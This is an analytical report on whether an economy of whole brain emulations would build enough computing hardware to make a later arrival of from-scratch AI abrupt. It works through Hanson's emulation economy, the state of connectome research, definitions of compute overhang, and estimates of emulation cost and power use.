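# Compute Overhang After an Emulation Economy: Would AI Built Later Arrive Faster?

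## Emulated minds, AI built from scratch, and the order in which they might arrive

Whole brain emulation is a proposed technology that would scan a particular human brain in fine detail, build a computer model from the scan, and run the model, which would then think and act as that person would. Nobody has done this. The main alternative is de novo AI, which engineers design or train from scratch. All of today's chatbots are de novo AI.

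If emulation came first, a society that employed emulated people would build a great deal of computing hardware to run them. Suppose that some years later somebody worked out how to make a de novo AI that thinks as well as a person on a small fraction of that hardware. The machines would already be installed, with power and cooling, and might suddenly be able to run something much more capable than the emulations they were bought for. Writers on AI call such a stock of hardware a compute overhang, and they disagree about how much it would matter.

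### Copying a brain without understanding it

In a 2012 talk, *Extraordinary Society of Emulated Minds*, the economist Robin Hanson of George Mason University said that emulation needs a way to scan brain tissue at fine spatial and chemical resolution, good enough models of every type of brain cell, and many fast parallel computers. If the scan is fitted to the cell models and they are connected as in the original brain, the emulation should respond to the world as the original did. It would hold a conversation and, given a reason, do a job.

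Scanning at the necessary resolution destroys the tissue. Technicians fix the brain chemically, cut it into slices tens of nanometres thick and photograph each slice with an electron microscope. Software traces every nerve fibre from slice to slice, and people correct its mistakes. The result is a connectome, a map of which neurons connect to which. The map does not show how strong the signal is at each contact, how the contact changes with learning, or how a dose of a signalling chemical affects the whole circuit, as the Russian science newspaper Троицкий вариант — Наука explains in *Можно ли запустить мозг по карте его связей?* (2026) (roughly, "Can you run a brain from a map of its connections?").

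The cell models have to supply the rest. In one of the simplest, the leaky integrate-and-fire neuron, a single voltage V follows the equation

τ · dV/dt = −(V − V_rest) + R · I

Here I is the incoming current, R the resistance of the cell membrane, V_rest the voltage of the cell at rest, and τ the time over which charge leaks away. When V reaches a threshold, the neuron fires and V drops back. More realistic models add the cell's branches, ion channels and chemistry. Max Schons, in *Building Brains on a Computer* (2026), estimates that a simple neuron model has 100 to 10,000 adjustable numbers and says that a detailed one often has millions. Researchers set these numbers by recording living neurons, and he considers the shortage of such recordings the field's main obstacle. He is less concerned about hardware, although he estimates that a human brain made of the simplest neurons would need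 about 20,000 graphics processors, the chips that also run AI.

Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues (2025), in *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025*, define a simulation as matching its target's outputs by any means, whereas an emulation must match them by running the same internal causes, at some chosen level of biological detail. Their example of a simulation is a language model trained on one person's diary. If asked about a childhood memory that the diary omits, the model would probably invent one, while an emulation would either retrieve the memory or report that it has none.

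Writers don't use these terms consistently. The Allen Institute's *How far are we from a human brain simulation* quotes Schons calling language models brain simulators "in a sense", but in his own essay he rejects that label because their architecture differs from the brain's. The term "digital twin" can also mislead. The Transmitter's *Stanford initiative aims to build digital twin of human* (2026) describes the new Stanford Digital Brain Project, which aims to produce one by training an AI model on about 14,000 hours of brain imaging from roughly 100 people. Part of that imaging is functional MRI, which tracks blood flow and oxygen and cannot pick out single neurons. Such a model might predict scans very well, but it would still be a simulation.

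The most important point for overhang is that an emulation's makers can succeed with hardly any idea of why a brain is intelligent, provided that they copy everything that might matter. They then need enough hardware to run all of it. Because the makers understand so little, Hanson treats his emulations as opaque boxes. In the early period he describes, nobody can extract the part that does music and use it on its own. The builders of de novo AI can use whatever design works, much as aircraft fly without feathers. If most of the copied detail turns out to be unnecessary for thinking, a later design could leave it out.

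### Hanson's emulation economy

Hanson asks what sort of economy would follow from emulated minds, setting aside whether they are feasible. He assumes ordinary supply and demand with light regulation, and looks at the period after the initial shock.

Most of the consequences Hanson describes follow from copying. A human worker needs a childhood and some years of training, but employers could train one emulation and then make a million copies with the same skills. They would choose carefully whom to scan, looking for smart, conscientious people who suit the new conditions, and Hanson guesses that most of the emulated population might descend from about 300 originals. Copying also makes odd working lives possible. A plumber might start the day by splitting into a thousand copies, each of which does one two-hour job. All but one of the copies then end, and the survivor takes the rest of the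 day off. The employer gets 2,000 hours of plumbing that day, and the plumber who lives this way remembers a life of leisure.

Wages then fall towards the cost of hardware. If an emulation can earn more than the rent on the computer that runs it, somebody can profit by renting another computer and making another copy, and this continues until the profit is gone. Biological people who compete for the same jobs face the same wage, and Hanson expects them to live on property and shares instead. In such an economy, demand for labour is demand for computers, and it continues even after every human-sized job has a worker.

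Growth would speed up because factories could make workers as well as tools. Hanson puts the doubling time of the present world economy at about 15 years and thinks a month, a week or less is conceivable for an economy of copyable workers. Over a year, monthly doubling would multiply output about 4,000-fold and weekly doubling more than four quadrillion-fold, so growth that fast could only be a short phase. Hanson also accepts that growth can't outpace people's ability to adapt to it. But even much slower growth would produce many computers quickly, and he expects computers to improve faster too, since their rate of improvement may depend on how many people make and use them rather than on how much time passes.

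Emulations could also run at different speeds, so their subjective time, meaning time as they experience it, would differ from calendar time. An emulation running 16 times faster than a biological brain lives through a year in about 23 days. At 16 million times human speed, a year takes two seconds. Hanson assumes that cost rises roughly in proportion to speed over a very wide range, so running a thousand times faster takes a thousand times as much hardware. Bosses would run fast, and retired emulations would run slowly and cheaply. Even rapid economic growth would seem slow to a fast enough emulation. If output doubled every week, an emulation running at about 52,000 times human speed would wait a thousand subjective years between doublings.

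Both the speeds and the light regulation are open to doubt. The largest brain simulation so far, described below, ran far slower than a real brain because its processors spent their time waiting for messages from one another, and faster chips alone would not fix that. A government that licensed copies or capped their number would end up with fewer emulations and less hardware. Hanson presents the competitive case as economists' standard reference point, and here it is something like an upper bound.

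### Two transitions

In this scenario, machines overtake people in two stages. The first transition is the arrival of emulations, and the second is the later arrival of AI built from scratch that surpasses them. In the wider debate on AI risk, takeoff means the passage from roughly human-level machine intelligence to far greater capability. People who expect takeoff to last days tend to have different worries from those who expect it to last decades.

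An overhang might make the second transition quick in at least two ways. The total amount of machine thinking could jump when the new AI first spreads across the existing computers, and capability could then climb steeply as the AI improves itself and its successors. A large stock of hardware might well produce the jump without the climb, and treating them as one event causes a good deal of confusion.

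Comparing the computing needs of the two kinds of mind requires a common unit. FLOP/s (floating-point operations per second) measures how many arithmetic steps a computer performs each second. An H100-equivalent is hardware equivalent to one Nvidia H100, a data-centre chip that analysts use as a benchmark for AI computing. Neither unit fits emulation perfectly because, according to Zanichelli and colleagues, simulations of mammalian brains run short of memory and of bandwidth between chips before they run short of processing power. A computer with plenty of FLOP/s may therefore still run an emulation poorly.

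### Emulation research in late 2026

The closest thing to a running human brain is a 2024 simulation by researchers at Fudan University. It had 86 billion neurons, as many as a human brain has, and ran on a supercomputer with 14,000 graphics processors. Schons reports that it covered about five minutes of brain activity at 1/120th of natural speed, which comes to about ten hours of computing. The team extrapolated the wiring from an MRI scan of one author's brain, but the scan was much too coarse to show individual cells, so the simulation was not a copy of that brain. Each neuron had 600 connections on average, a fifth to a tenth of the real figure. The run showed that hardware on this scale can simulate that many simple neurons, but it gave no reason to think they would amount to a mind.

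Complete wiring maps of the brain exist only for small animals. The map of an adult female fruit fly's brain has 139,255 neurons and about 50 million synapses. In September 2026 Google Research's *A connectomics milestone* announced a complete map of the male fly's brain and central nervous system, the largest so far. For humans, Zanichelli and colleagues describe a cubic millimetre of cortex, less than a millionth of the brain, in which people have fully checked 104 of some 16,000 neurons. Recordings of neural activity are even less complete. No team has recorded more than 90 per cent of any animal's neurons at once, and the record for the worm *C. elegans*, which has about 300 neurons, is roughly half.

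A fly model from Berkeley, also from 2024, best shows what researchers can do with a good map. The modellers gave every neuron the simple equation above, with the same threshold and time constants throughout, because nobody can measure them cell by cell. They based the strength of each link on the number of synapses. When they switched on the sugar-sensing neurons, activity spread through the network to the motor neuron that extends the fly's proboscis, which identified the cells in between. Experimenters then used light to activate those cells in living flies. Троицкий вариант — Наука reports that some of the predictions held and some failed. This is real science, but its scope is modest. Schons notes that the modellers silenced most of the virtual brain so that it would not interfere with feeding, and the simulated fly did not fly, learn or sing.

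In March 2026 the start-up Eon Systems joined this model to a simulated fly body and announced that it had uploaded a fly. Futurism's *Researchers Upload Fly's Brain to Matrix, Let It Control Virtual Body* reported the company's claim that this was the first embodied whole-brain emulation with several behaviours, and its plans to emulate a mouse and eventually a human. *No, we haven’t uploaded a fly yet* questioned how the brain model could steer the body when it seemed to lack the fly's equivalent of a spinal cord, and reported that some neuroscientists accused Eon of gross misrepresentation. Carboncopies' *No, a Fruit Fly has not been uploaded* called for agreed tests of success before anyone makes such claims.

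Two weeks after Eon's announcement, a preprint responded with an experiment in which a network based on a *worm's* connectome drove the same sort of virtual fly, according to The Transmitter's *‘Digital sphinx’ raises questions about connectome models*. A peer reviewer of the paper, *The digital sphinx*, explains that the lifelike movement came from training a deliberately absurd brain by reinforcement learning, which rewarded the network for moving well. Training can evidently supply what the wiring does not, so realistic behaviour in a simulation is weak evidence of emulation. The same problem would arise with a human model that talked convincingly.

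### Which would come first

Schons gives the most specific recent dates. He thinks a well-validated emulation of a fly or a larval fish could arrive in three to eight years. He suggests that, if that works, a convincing mouse emulation could follow in the 2030s for about a billion dollars, and a human one by the late 2040s for tens of billions. He calls these figures optimistic. For the human emulation, he allows for ten times the cost and another 20 to 50 years, which extends the range to the end of the century.

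An emulation economy may arrive later than even the early end of that range. Schons expects researchers to pool data from many brains, so the first human emulations would be generic and carry nobody's memories or personality. In Hanson's scenario, however, employers want copies of a particular excellent lawyer. A generic adult would presumably have to learn the job first, and could do so only if the model included plasticity, the changes in wiring by which brains learn. Schons lists plasticity among the components that any real emulation must have, and says no existing model has all of them.

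De novo AI is advancing fast and has far more money and people behind it than emulation does. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that fewer than 500 people worldwide work directly on brain emulation. On Schons's optimistic schedule, emulation would arrive first only if de novo AI stayed below human level for two more decades. Some people expect it to take that long, but most who compare the two technologies expect AI to arrive first, and the fly work gives little reason to disagree.

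AI already helps emulation research, but it may not speed it up enough to change which arrives first. PATHFINDER, a neuron-tracing tool from Google Research, cuts the human checking of brain maps by a factor of about 80. Schons doubts that such gains will multiply along the whole pipeline, because much of the work is handling tissue, which can go no faster than the chemistry allows. AI good enough to remove those obstacles would probably be close to human level itself, in which case AI built from scratch would still arrive before emulation.

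So an emulation-first future is conditional, and the most likely route to it is a long, deliberate halt to advanced AI development while emulation research continues with the tools it has. Some people find this attractive because an emulated person would start out with human values. Even *A case that whole brain emulation research is net harmful* grants that an emulation would be aligned or mostly aligned "in a sense", though it warns that an uploaded human would be both very powerful and cut off from humanity. In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom compared the emulation-first and AI-first paths and pointed out that the transition to AI would still be to come after emulation. Anyone who proposes emulation under a halt therefore has to ask what happens when the halt ends, or when the emulations learn to build AI, in a world whose data centres are by then full of hardware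 for running minds.

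## What a compute overhang is, and whether hardware in use counts as one

Data centres full of emulations have no computing power to spare. Whether their hardware can still count as an overhang depends on the definition, and writers on AI have used several.

Most definitions of a compute overhang start with cheap hardware that exists before the software to use it. In *Why We Need Friendly AI*, Muehlhauser and Bostrom (2014) imagine that computing power keeps doubling while the algorithms for human-like general intelligence prove very hard to find. By the time somebody finds them, there is a vast amount of cheap hardware to run them on. The AI spreads across this hardware in copies, which soon outnumber humanity. Bostrom (2014) gives almost the same definition in *The Kinetics of an Intelligence Explosion*, a chapter of *Superintelligence*. When human-level software first exists, there may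 already be enough computing power to run "vast numbers of copies at great speed". He calls this a hardware overhang, and other writers call it a computing overhang or compute overhang.

A ratio makes the definition exact:

overhang ratio = C / a

Here C is the hardware that exists when the new software arrives, and a is the hardware needed to run one human-equivalent AI, meaning an AI that does as much mental work in a day as one person. If the world has ten million H100-equivalents and one AI needs ten of them, C/a is a million, so the hardware could run a million AIs. If C/a is 1, the first AI uses every computer on Earth and there is no overhang. The ratio is an upper limit, since some machines will have too little memory and some owners won't give theirs up. It can also be calculated for one company or country, with C counting only the hardware it controls.

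Bostrom points out that the surplus hardware could run fewer copies at higher speed. He also suggests, with less confidence, that it could make each copy a better thinker. Hardware a million times what one human-speed AI needs might run a million AIs at human speed or a thousand AIs at a thousand times human speed. Running them faster requires a program that many processors can work on at once. If each step has to wait for the one before, extra chips provide more copies but little extra speed.

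Bostrom also describes a content overhang, such as internet text that a new AI has not yet read, and an algorithm overhang, which is a set of improvements that somebody has worked out in advance. Either could make takeoff faster, but both could exist whether or not emulations came first, so they matter less here.

### Why late AI might arrive more sharply than early AI

The overhang ratio is central to an argument by Carl Shulman and Anders Sandberg about when AI arrives. They presented the argument in *Implications of a software-limited singularity* (2010) at a philosophy conference in Munich, and Sandberg summarised it the next day in *Why early singularities are softer* (2010). "Singularity" in both titles means the upheaval they expect once AI is good enough to improve AI.

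Shulman and Sandberg began with a forecast that the roboticist Hans Moravec and others had made in various forms. It says that processors as powerful as a human brain will become cheap by about 2040, human-level AI will follow within two or three decades, and an intelligence explosion will come after that. The second step is weak because people could have a fast enough computer and still not know how to program a mind. Shulman and Sandberg looked at how much hardware had actually helped in fields such as chess, text processing and computer vision. It had helped somewhat, but better software often brought bigger jumps. Since 1970, hardware capacity had grown a billionfold and the number of people in computer science about twentyfold, but AI had improved far less. Sandberg suggests that the necessary inventions have to come one after another. Researchers need the result of one experiment before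 they can design the next, so ten thousand people working for a year probably can't match a thousand people working for ten.

This leaves open whether AI is hardware-limited, because there isn't yet enough computing power, or software-limited, because nobody yet knows how to use that power. Shulman and Sandberg's main point is that the answer affects how suddenly AI arrives as well as when. They assume that an AI's effective intelligence rises with its hardware, because more hardware lets it run faster, think harder or exist in more copies.

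Suppose first that AI is hardware-limited, meaning that researchers know roughly how to build it and lack only a big enough computer. The first team to succeed will probably have an enormous budget, and its first AI will use nearly all the hardware the team can afford, leaving little for a second copy. The number of AIs can then grow only as fast as factories produce computers and engineers improve them, so the early part of the explosion proceeds at about the pace of Moore's law.

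Now suppose AI is software-limited. Computers became powerful enough years ago and have kept improving, while researchers were stuck on a design problem. When they solve it, the hardware to run a great many copies already exists, so the explosion can start at once.

The longer researchers take to find the software for AI, the more plentiful hardware will be when AI arrives. Late AI should therefore be more sudden than early AI, and Sandberg thinks it is hard to make a coherent case for AI that is both late and smooth. Anna Salamon (2011), then at the Singularity Institute, wrote that most AI researchers at the time suspected software was the bottleneck, and reasoned that if they were right, the first human-level AIs might run far faster than people from the start.

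The size of the effect depends on the doubling time. Bostrom quotes a version of Moore's law in which computing power per dollar doubles every 18 months. Suppose a project could afford just enough hardware for one AI in some year, but the software came ten years later. The same budget would then buy enough hardware to run about 100 AIs. After 15 years it would be enough for about 1,000, and after 30 years about a million. The effect depends on the accumulated hardware, which usually takes years to build up. An emulation economy might accumulate it far more quickly. At the monthly doubling that Hanson considers conceivable, a thousandfold increase would take ten months.

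### Two complications

The first complication is that hardware and software can partly replace each other. Unlimited hardware may make up for poor algorithms, and excellent algorithms may make up for a small computer. *Superintelligence 27 pathways and enablers*, a post from an online reading group on Bostrom's book, illustrates this with a set of curves. Each curve joins the combinations of hardware and software that play the board game Go equally well.

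In that case, a falls as programmers learn more. Let B be the hardware of the best-funded project. The first human-level AI arrives when a falls to B. If a has been falling smoothly, the two are about equal on that day, and the overhang ratio for the whole world is only C/B. If the project owned one per cent of the world's hardware, there would be room for about 100 AIs, including its own. For a ratio in the millions, a would have to drop suddenly from more hardware than anybody has to much less than many people have. Bostrom thinks this is possible, because programmers might lack one key insight for years after everything else is in place, and an AI that finally had it could leap from below human level to far above. Without a leap like this, late arrival does not guarantee a large overhang.

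The other complication is that companies now build AI by training a model on an enormous body of text and then running the finished model, and training takes far more hardware than running one copy. As a rough calculation, suppose training lasts three months and covers 20 trillion tokens, which are fragments of words. That is about 2.6 million tokens a second. Processing a token takes roughly three times as much computing in training as in ordinary use, so the same machines could later handle nearly 8 million a second. If one human-equivalent AI needed ten tokens a second, the machines could run more than 700,000 of them. Chips generate text less efficiently than they train on it, so the true figure might be a good deal lower, but it would still be far above one.

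The pseudonymous writer devrandom (2024), in *We are headed into an extreme compute overhang*, estimates that millions of copies of a human-level AI could be run if it were built like today's language models. The research group Forethought, in *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, similarly expects that soon after AI can automate AI research, its owners could run orders of magnitude more copies of it than there are leading human AI researchers.

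This weakens Shulman and Sandberg's contrast. A company could be very short of hardware for training and still own enough to run a vast number of copies once training ends, so early AI might also arrive fairly suddenly. Trained AI would therefore bring an overhang even without an emulation economy, and the question is how much an emulation economy would add to it. Emulation is different because its makers copy a brain that has already done its learning. If the first emulation uses all the hardware its makers can afford, they have no leftover training cluster on which to run copies.

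### Sandberg's suggestion about emulation

Sandberg saw brain emulation as a possible way to avoid a late, sharp arrival of AI. He wrote that if the software for AI is stuck, people might try to bring about a different transition sooner, and that work on scanning and neuroscience could hasten emulation. He hoped that hardware would be the last obstacle, in which case emulations would arrive gradually. But he also saw that "hardware overhang applies to brain emulations too", because neuroscience might be the last obstacle, and then plenty of computers would already be available for the first working emulation.

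Sandberg went on to say that emulations might yield insights into thinking that set off AI development. He considered this fairly good news, because the insights would come early and the resulting AI would be limited by hardware. The overhang argument points the other way, because emulations would also bring the hardware forward, and the AI would be hardware-limited only if the insights came first. If emulated researchers work out how to build AI in their first few months, when a few thousand of them occupy all the suitable machines, Sandberg is probably right. If they need long enough for the emulation economy to double its hardware twenty times, there will be about a million times as much hardware when AI arrives. Sandberg's post, which summarizes a talk on a different subject, doesn't discuss how much hardware emulations might cause people to build.

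### Idle machines, unspent money and busy machines

In Shulman and Sandberg's software-limited case, computers are more powerful than their existing uses require. In an emulation economy, the computers are already used to run emulations, and the standard definitions differ on whether hardware in use counts as a compute overhang.

A short post, *Taboo “compute overhang”*, says the term has no agreed definition. Its author asked some friends what it meant and got different answers. The most common was that there is already enough hardware for human-level AI, which the author does not consider a useful concept. The post suggests avoiding the term or defining it each time, and its preferred definition is that the largest training runs could quickly be made larger. *Hardware overhang* (2018), from the AI forecasting research group AI Impacts, instead uses the term for hardware that people can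 divert to powerful AI as soon as the software exists. *Computing Overhang*, an entry on LessWrong, a discussion site that has hosted much of this debate, emphasises new algorithms that use existing computing power far more efficiently than the old ones did.

These definitions mix up three situations, and it helps to try them on three imaginary owners.

The plainest kind of overhang, and the closest to what Muehlhauser and Bostrom describe, is an empty data centre that has power and cooling but nothing running on its machines. If somebody invents human-level AI, the owner can install it the same day, and the amount of thinking done in the building goes from nothing to C/a human-equivalents without displacing any other work. An emulation economy would have little of this kind of overhang. In Hanson's competitive version, somebody would soon fill an idle machine with another copy of an emulation,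 so the only unused capacity would be spare machines in case of breakdowns and perhaps some quiet hours between jobs.

Another owner is a firm with ten billion dollars and no chips. If it gets the new AI, it can buy or rent computers and expand quickly. Bostrom notes that the cost depends on how much hardware the AI needs at first. A program that runs on a personal computer could grow by a factor of thousands for about a million dollars, while one that fills a supercomputer would cost far more to multiply. The firm has an overhang in the sense that *Taboo “compute overhang”* prefers, since its largest run could soon be much larger, but the world as a whole may not have one. If every chip is already busy, the firm's purchases take chips from other users and raise the price, and C stays the same until factories deliver more chips, some of them paid for by the firm. In an emulation economy the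 price would already be high, because Bostrom expects investors to bid it up to about what one more emulation can earn.

The third owner has a data centre full of working emulations. No hardware is idle and there may be no unspent money, so by those two tests there is no overhang. Under LessWrong's definition, there is still an overhang if the new AI uses the machines much more efficiently. Under AI Impacts' definition, there is one if the owner can divert the machines to the new AI. Only this third case fits the subject of this report, because nearly all the hardware in a competitive emulation economy would be in use.

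One could object that calling busy machines an overhang stretches the word too far. The If Anyone Builds It website, in *Isn't it important to race ahead because of "hardware overhang"?*, describes and rejects an argument that busy machines even protect against sudden change. According to that argument, if the smartest AIs always occupied a large part of the world's hardware, no single breakthrough could release thousands of much faster ones, and people would have time to adapt. If the argument also applied to emulations, an emulation economy would be about as safe as possible, since the smartest minds available would already fill its computers.

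But that would follow only if the next kind of mind needed about as much hardware as the last. A processor running an emulation can be fully in use while computing details of brain cells that make no difference to the thought. An AI that didn't need those details could do more with the same processor, so hardware in use can still be an overhang. The website's separate objection, that intelligence may have thresholds, concerns how abruptly AI improves rather than whether hardware in use counts.

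### What changes when the machines are busy

With busy machines, a simple count of the AIs that would fit is no longer enough, because the new AIs replace workers who were already there. Let e be the hardware that one human-equivalent emulation needs. Before de novo AI arrives, the stock supports C/e emulations. If all of it changes use, it supports C/a AIs. The amount of machine thinking has then risen by a factor of

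(C/a) / (C/e) = e/a

which is the efficiency gap. C has cancelled out. With an efficiency gap of 100, machine thinking rises a hundredfold whether the emulations had a thousand data centres or a million.

The size of the stock does matter when we compare the emulation economy with a world that never had emulations. Suppose, using invented round numbers, that an emulation economy has 100 billion chips, an emulation needs 10, and a de novo AI needs a tenth of one. The chips support 10 billion emulations, and later a trillion AIs. If a world without emulations would have had 2 billion chips when the same AI arrived, it could run 20 billion AIs. The emulation economy therefore has 50 times as many AIs as the other world. This factor of 50 comes entirely from its larger stock, and measures how much difference emulations have made to the number of AIs. The hundredfold rise over its own emulated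 workforce comes entirely from the efficiency gap, and measures how big the change would look to people already living among emulations. Claims about the overhang can easily switch between these two numbers.

The same efficiency gap gives hardware owners a reason to switch. Rents are already about as high as an emulation's earnings, so a firm with ordinary software can't profit by outbidding one. But a firm whose AI does a hundred people's work on the same hardware can offer several times the rent and still make a large profit, at least until the new workers bring wages down. High prices therefore wouldn't keep efficient AI out, but laws might. Emulations that own their hardware might also refuse to sell it, which seems quite likely if they are running on it. So hardware in use is an overhang only to the extent that someone can switch it to the new AI.

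### The argument in full

Once all the emulations' hardware has been switched to AI, the overhang is gone, and further growth has to come from new hardware or better software. An argument for a faster takeoff as well as a sudden jump therefore needs a premise about what the AIs do next. Bostrom's framework suggests that they could work on improving AI. He treats the rate of improvement as the effort applied to a system divided by the system's resistance to improvement. A large stock of hardware could supply the effort by letting many AIs work on AI design at the same time.

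The argument then has five premises.

1. Emulations lead to a very large stock of computing hardware, much larger than the world would otherwise have had when de novo AI arrived.
2. De novo AI needs far less hardware than an emulation for the same amount of work, and it can run on the same machines.
3. Those machines change use quickly, before ordinary growth would have supplied a comparable amount of computing power anyway.
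4. De novo AI arrives in one step. Shortly beforehand, nobody has software that can replace emulations at lower cost, and shortly afterwards somebody has software that can replace nearly all of them.
5. A larger stock of hardware speeds what follows, because more AIs working on AI make capability rise faster.

Therefore the takeoff that follows emulations is faster and more abrupt than it would have been without them.

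"Faster" and "more abrupt" depend on different premises. An abrupt jump requires the first four. If AI improved gradually, owners would replace emulations a few at a time, and there would be no sudden change. Growth after AI arrived could still be faster, because the large stock of hardware would still exist and the fifth premise might still hold. The fifth premise could also fail on its own if improving AI depended on slow experiments that extra researchers could not speed up.

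## How much hardware an emulation economy would build

Employers will fill data centres with emulations only if an emulation costs less to run than its work is worth. So the first premise, that emulations lead to a very large stock of hardware, depends on how much an emulation costs to run.

### The cost of one emulation

In *Whole Brain Emulation*, Sandberg and Bostrom (2008) estimated how much computing power it would take to emulate a human brain at different levels of detail. A coarse emulation tracks when each neuron fires. Finer ones also track the electrical currents in each part of the cell, then its metabolism, and eventually single molecules. Participants in their workshop considered three levels most plausible, and AI Impacts (2015) gives the estimates for these as 10^18, 10^22 and 10^25 FLOP/s. An H100 does about 6.7 × 10^13 ordinary arithmetic operations a second, so emulating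 one brain at these levels would take roughly 15,000, 150 million and 150 billion chips.

Seventeen years later, still nobody knows which level is right. Zanichelli and colleagues call the requirements "radically uncertain" and work out two reference cases instead. The lighter one uses the leaky integrate-and-fire neuron and a simple synapse. The heavier one divides each neuron into five compartments, each with its own equations for the ion channels, and includes synapses that weaken with use and then recover.

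In the heavier case, nearly all the computing goes on synapses. Suppose a human brain has 170 trillion of them. If the computer updates each synapse every tenth of a millisecond, with about eight operations per update, the total is

1.7 × 10^14 synapses × 10,000 updates a second × 8 operations ≈ 1.4 × 10^19 FLOP/s

Schons gives a rounded figure of about 10^19.

Most of these updates are wasted, because a typical neuron fires only a few times a second and little happens at its synapses in between. An event-driven program updates a synapse only when a signal arrives. This seems to save less than the several orders of magnitude that Zanichelli and colleagues expect even in the heavier case, because the computer still has to keep stepping through the equations for the neurons themselves, which change continuously. At up to 4 million FLOP/s each, their figure for a mouse neuron, 86 billion neurons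 need about 3 × 10^17 FLOP/s, however much is saved on synapses. With some allowance for overhead, 3 × 10^17 to 10^18 FLOP/s seems a fair estimate, which cuts the total by a factor of roughly 15 to 45.

Event-driven programs reduce memory needs much less than they reduce arithmetic, because the computer still has to store the state of every synapse, including inactive ones. Schons puts the memory for a human brain at one to three petabytes. An H100 has 80 gigabytes, so the emulation would need 12,500 to 37,500 chips to hold it, whereas the arithmetic alone would need about 4,500 to 15,000. A reasonable central estimate is 20,000 H100-equivalents, with a range of perhaps 10,000 to 40,000.

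That figure could easily be too low. Neither reference case includes long-term plasticity, which an emulation would need to learn a job. The changes happen slowly and need little extra arithmetic, but each synapse would have to store more numbers, which might double the memory. Engineers might offset this by using less precise numbers and leaving out the weakest synapses, although nobody has shown that a brain model would still work after such pruning. Modeling neurons with hundreds of compartments would require far more hardware. If the middle of the three plausible levels from 2008 is necessary, an emulation would need several thousand times as many chips.

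Real simulations have also performed worse than these calculations suggest. The Fudan simulation ran 65 to 119 times slower than real time, depending on how often its neurons fired. A Japanese simulation of the cerebellum, with 68 billion neurons on 82,944 nodes of the K supercomputer, ran 578 times slower than real time.

Memory also limits where Hanson's rule that cost is proportional to speed holds. Grace (2015), in *Time flies when robots rule the earth*, explains that a slowed emulation needs as much memory as before. Slowing down therefore saves money only until memory becomes the main cost. Using rough prices for computing and storage, Hanson guessed that this would happen at about one ten-billionth of human speed, but on the figures above it happens near human speed.

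The difference probably comes from the kind of memory. A very slow emulation could be stored on hard disks, but one running at human speed needs its synapse data in fast memory next to the processors. An owner who buys 20,000 H100s for their memory also gets enough computing power to run the emulation at one to four times human speed. A modest speed-up could then cost almost nothing extra, if the links between chips were fast enough.

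### When an emulation becomes worth hiring

Renting 20,000 chips at $2 per chip-hour costs $40,000 an hour. A skilled professional costs an employer perhaps $200 an hour, so the emulation is about 200 times too expensive. If it ran at four times human speed on the same chips, it would still be 50 times too expensive.

A 200-fold fall in cost would make emulated lawyers and surgeons competitive, but emulations would still be too expensive to do most of the economy's work. The world's 3.5 billion or so workers earn very roughly $60 trillion a year, or around $8 an hour each. To compete with the average worker, emulations would have to become another 25 times cheaper, or about 5,000 times cheaper in all. The required fall would be somewhat smaller if employers copied only unusually good workers, as Hanson expects.

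The cost can fall in two ways. If e is the number of chips that one emulation needs and p is the price of a chip-hour, then

cost per hour = e × p

and either number can fall. The table shows three ways to reach $200 an hour. To make the comparison concrete, it assumes 100 million emulations and a de novo AI that needs ten chips. Both are invented numbers.

| What gets cheaper | Chips per emulation | Price per chip-hour | Chips for 100 million emulations | Efficiency gap |
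|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only the hardware | 20,000 | 1 cent | 2 trillion | 2,000 |
| Both, equally | 1,400 | 14 cents | 140 billion | 140 |
| Only the emulation | 100 | $2 | 10 billion | 10 |

All three worlds have the same number of emulated workers at the same cost, but the first has 200 times as much hardware as the last and an efficiency gap 200 times as wide. The two conditions for a large overhang, plentiful hardware and a wide efficiency gap, therefore tend to occur together. If emulations stay inefficient and hardware becomes very cheap, the world builds an enormous amount of it, which de novo AI can use much more efficiently.

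The first emulations would probably be wasteful, because their makers would copy features without understanding them. But a firm that halved the hardware each emulation needed could run twice as many workers on the same machines, so firms would have a strong incentive to trim emulations. Trimming might not take much understanding. Engineers could leave out one feature at a time and check whether a copy still did its job, though the copy might object to being altered.

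Specialised chips could also cut the cost of emulations. Zanichelli and colleagues mention Intel's brain-inspired Hala Point machine, which has 1.15 billion neurons and 128 billion synapses. About 1,300 of them would match a human brain's synapse count. Chips this specialised might do little for a de novo AI, so they might not add much to the overhang.

Even if chips were cheap, electricity would limit how many emulations could run. An H100, with its share of the server and cooling, draws about a kilowatt, so an emulation running on 20,000 of them would draw 20 megawatts, about a million times as much as a human brain. At seven cents a kilowatt-hour, its electricity would cost $1,400 an hour, seven times the professional's wage, even if the chips were free. All the world's electricity would run only about 175,000 such emulations. If each used a fiftieth of the energy, its electricity would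 cost $28 an hour, which an employer could afford, but the world's supply would still run only about nine million.

Hardware might improve 200-fold within a few decades. According to Zanichelli and colleagues, peak arithmetic speed has grown about threefold every two years, memory bandwidth 1.6-fold and the bandwidth between chips 1.4-fold. At those rates a 200-fold gain takes about ten years for arithmetic, 22 for memory bandwidth and 31 for the links between chips. They also compare Japan's Earth Simulator, which had ten terabytes of memory in 2004, with El Capitan in the United States, which had 5.4 petabytes two decades later. That is a 540-fold increase, and at the same pace a 200-fold gain takes about 17 years. These trends don't account for prices, so they are only a rough guide to when an emulation would become affordable.

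### If the hardware is ready first

Sandberg's 2010 post raised the possibility that hardware would be plentiful before the neuroscience was ready, so there would already be enough computers to run the first working emulation. Scanning, the third requirement for emulation, could cause the same delay.

Sandberg (2014), in *Monte Carlo model of brain emulation development*, simulated 100,000 futures, drawing the unknown quantities at random, to estimate how often each ingredient would come last. For each future, he drew a level of detail from a distribution centred on the electrical behaviour of cells, looked up the computing power it requires, and drew a hardware budget between $1 million and $1 billion. To estimate when that budget would buy enough computing power, he fitted an S-shaped curve to a random sample of historical data on computing, so that Moore's law eventually levelled off.

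In Sandberg's model, serious work on scanning starts at a random date in the next 30 years and succeeds about ten years later, give or take ten. The neuroscience starts at the same time, but he had no good basis for predicting how long it would take, so he gave it a spread of 30 years. Emulation arrives when all three ingredients are ready.

Hardware never became good enough in 20 per cent of his scenarios. Where emulation did arrive, it came before 2064 half the time. Hardware was the last ingredient to arrive in 56 per cent of scenarios, neuroscience in 35 per cent and scanning in 8 per cent.

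Sandberg also counted how many emulations $1 million of hardware could run when the first one worked. He chose $1 million because an emulation at about that price could compete with a human worker. When hardware was the last requirement to be met, the count was between 0.001 and 1, so the first emulations were up to a thousand times too expensive to compete. Today's chips would fall near the bottom of this range, because the 20,000 needed for one emulation would cost $600 million at $30,000 each.

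When scanning or neuroscience came last, the count stayed below 1,000 in half of his scenarios, but it reached several billion in a quarter of them and 10^16 in a tenth.

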